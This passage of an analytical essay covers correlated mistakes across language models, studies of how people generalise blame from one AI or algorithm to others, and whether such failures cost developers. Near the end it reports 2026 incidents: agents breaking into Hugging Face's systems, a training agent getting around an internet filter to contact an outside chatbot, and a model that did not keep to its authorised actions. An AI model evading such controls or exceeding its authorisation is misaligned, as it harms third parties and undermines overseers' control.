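Models from different developers have different weights, and nobody makes a joint decision for all of them, but they can still make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. They counted how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

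| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected if models guessed at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Some of this agreement would occur even between unrelated test-takers, because one wrong answer is often more tempting than the rest. Random guessing is therefore a low baseline, and a comparison with people taking the same test would be more informative. Kim and colleagues cite a comparison with people on creative tasks, where Wenger and Kenett found that language models' responses resembled each other much more than people's did.

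On the HuggingFace leaderboard, having the same developer raised models' agreement on wrong answers by only 6.6 percentage points, and sharing a basic design raised it by a further 7.6. On Helm, a shared developer added only 2.2 points. More accurate models agreed more often on their mistakes, even when their developers and designs differed. If this continues, models from competing companies may become more alike as they improve.

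A few pairs of models behaved almost like copies. Two Llama models, one of them an image-processing model built on the other's family, gave the same answer on 97 per cent of the questions that both got wrong. Google's Text Unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 did so on 99.9 per cent of theirs, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement linking the two. Buyers who chose both for a second opinion would have gained very little.

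Random word choice does not guarantee variety within a single model either. Kim and colleagues cite Wu and colleagues (2024), who found that code written by one language model varied less than the code in its training data. Changing the prompt or making the word choice more random did not solve the problem.

The hiring simulation in Kim and colleagues' paper shows how this can affect the people whom models judge. Each of 20 firms used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants for the same job, then interviewed the top quarter. About 20 per cent of applicants got no interview anywhere. That figure would have been only 0.3 per cent if the firms' rankings had been unrelated, and 75 per cent if all the firms had used one model that always gave the same ranking. The different models therefore agreed more than separate judges would, but less than exact copies. Some of that agreement was reasonable,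 since competent firms should all reject an applicant who is plainly unsuited to the job.

These results concern models' mistakes, not developers' decisions about how much care to take. Two developers whose models misunderstand the same question still decide separately whether to pay for more testing. Correlated errors therefore do not remove dilution among developers, though they do give the public a reason to judge developers together.

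### Whether people blame all AI for one failure

The public seems to generalise from one AI system to others. In experiments reported in *The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024), Americans read about an assistant at work. In one version, the assistant deliberately downloaded malicious software as an excuse for falling behind, disrupting everyone else's work. In the other, it followed normal procedure. Participants then rated, on a scale from one to seven, how likely the assistant and the group it belonged to were to behave immorally.

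In the first experiment, 720 participants answered questions about chatbot or human assistants. In the second, the assistant was named Ezal, and 684 participants answered questions about AIs or humans in general. The table shows how much higher the ratings were after the misconduct than after normal work.

| Who misbehaved | Rise for the individual | Group | Rise for the group |
|---|---|---|---|
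| A chatbot assistant | 1.90 | Chatbot assistants | 1.19 |
| A human assistant | 2.63 | Human assistants | 0.82 |
| Ezal, an AI | 2.79 | AIs in general | 1.10 |
| Ezal, a human | 2.88 | Humans in general | 0.10 |

The misconduct damaged the reputation of AIs in general but had no detectable effect on that of humans in general. Manoli and colleagues call this a double standard and suggest that people see AIs as more alike than humans. However, humanity is an unusual comparison group because everyone belongs to it and people learn nothing new about it from one more bad employee. The growers of a region or the members of a profession are more like the human assistants in the first experiment. In that experiment, the damage spread to both chatbots and human assistants. The difference between the two was not statistically significant, but it was close enough that a larger study might find a significant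 difference.

Even after reading about a bad AI, participants rated AIs in general at 3.61 for likely immorality, while those who read about a well-behaved human rated humans at 4.05. The reputation of AIs fell further than that of humans but remained better, and it may have fallen further simply because it started higher.

Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023), in *Algorithmic Transference*, found that people generalize a mistake more from one algorithm to another than from one person to another in the same job. Their 13 studies, with 3,724 participants in all, concerned mistakes in public services. In one, people read that the state of Arkansas had cut a disabled woman's home care from 56 hours a week to 32, and that either an algorithm or a person had made the decision. They then rated how likely an algorithm or a person doing the same job in Kentucky was to miscalculate. The average was 5.32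 out of seven for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person. The gap was about the same in a later study of people who worked or had trained in technology, so unfamiliarity with computers is unlikely to explain it.

People may have expected more mistakes from algorithms before they read about any failure. Longoni and colleagues dealt with this in later studies by telling everyone that between 35 and 40 per cent of benefit calculations were inaccurate. The gap remained. They then told some participants that different contractors trained the algorithms for each state, and that the algorithms therefore had very little in common:

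| What participants read | Another algorithm | Another person |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about differences | 5.28 | 4.39 |
| The algorithms have little in common | 4.64 | 4.45 |

With that information, the remaining difference between algorithms and people was not significant. This supports the explanation that people treat algorithms as alike. It also suggests that a careful developer could protect itself from a careless one by telling customers who built its system and how it differs from others, which would give them a reason to judge the system on its own record. Growers put their own stickers on apples for the same reason.

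But such a claim has to be true. Longoni and colleagues studied government algorithms built by separate contractors, which they considered unlikely to resemble each other. Language models that often choose the same wrong answer resemble each other more, and a developer who denied this to customers would be misleading them. The public's generalising about AI may be partly an overreaction and partly sensible. The studies of public opinion cannot show how much of it is sensible, because none of them compares what people expected of a second system with how often it failed.

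Participants also rated the chance of an error lower when an algorithm only assisted a person who made the final decision (4.30) than when it decided alone (5.39).

Lost trust can also affect what people say they would do. Parents who read about an algorithm's mistakes in another state were less willing to apply for family benefits if their own state used an algorithm. Their reluctance averaged 3.97 out of seven, compared with 2.93 among parents who read about a person's mistakes. No participant had to give up any money, though, and people who need a benefit may apply regardless of what they think of the system.

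### Whether the failures cost the developer anything

A bad reputation disciplines a developer only if people blame the developer. Manoli and colleagues cite studies suggesting that they can, in which people blamed the firms that used service robots more than the robots themselves. Longoni and colleagues cite contrary evidence from Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi, who found that people reacted less negatively to a brand's harmful mistake when an algorithm had made it than when a person had.

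*Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, describes commercial success as a means of doing research and influencing policy and industry norms, so the company has something to lose if customers leave. It also wants Claude to be helpful while avoiding unsafe, unethical or deceptive actions. If customers punish such actions, avoiding them also supports Anthropic's commercial success. The document states the company's intentions and is not evidence that customers do so.

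After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI slowed its own work several times. Axios (2026), in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, reported on 18 August that the company had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. In September, after an agent in training got around an internet filter and contacted an outside chatbot, OpenAI said it would pause all other training, testing and tool use involving its most capable models (Press Trust of India, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*). It also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Reuters (2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, said the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

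Delays like these are expensive, so something must have outweighed the cost, but it need not have been reputation. A company whose agents have broken into another firm's computers may fear lawsuits, new regulation or a worse accident, and its staff may think it wrong to continue. In the case of GPT-6.1 Astra, the company acted on its own tests before customers had used the model. It may have wanted to protect its reputation, but it would have done the same if it cared only about safety.

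OpenAI's reported revenue shows no sign that customers left. In mid-August, *ChatGPT maker OpenAI's revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO* (The Business Times, 2026) put the company's run rate above US$40 billion. By late September, unnamed sources had told Axios that annual recurring revenue was close to $70 billion (*OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B*, 2026). If both figures are right and measure the same thing, revenue grew by up to 75 per cent in under seven weeks. But the figures may be wrong, and they may not be comparable, because a run rate usually projects recent sales over a year, while recurring revenue may count only subscriptions and similar contracts.

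Even an accurate figure would not show what the incidents cost OpenAI, because nobody knows how much the company would have earned without them. It began releasing a new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September, and customers may have bought it despite their doubts. Business customers may also need months to change supplier, so a few weeks of sales reveal little about the incidents' effect.

The attack also harmed Hugging Face rather than OpenAI's paying customers. A customer whose own work goes well has little reason to expect a worse product, even if the same model has seriously harmed someone else.

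Comparing OpenAI's sales with those of its rivals, as Carcello and Li compared British companies with foreign ones, would remove some of these difficulties. But if people blame all AI for one developer's failure, the rivals lose customers too, and the comparison would understate the damage. Researchers would also need to compare OpenAI with businesses that the public does not associate with AI, or with a developer whose customers clearly regard it as different.
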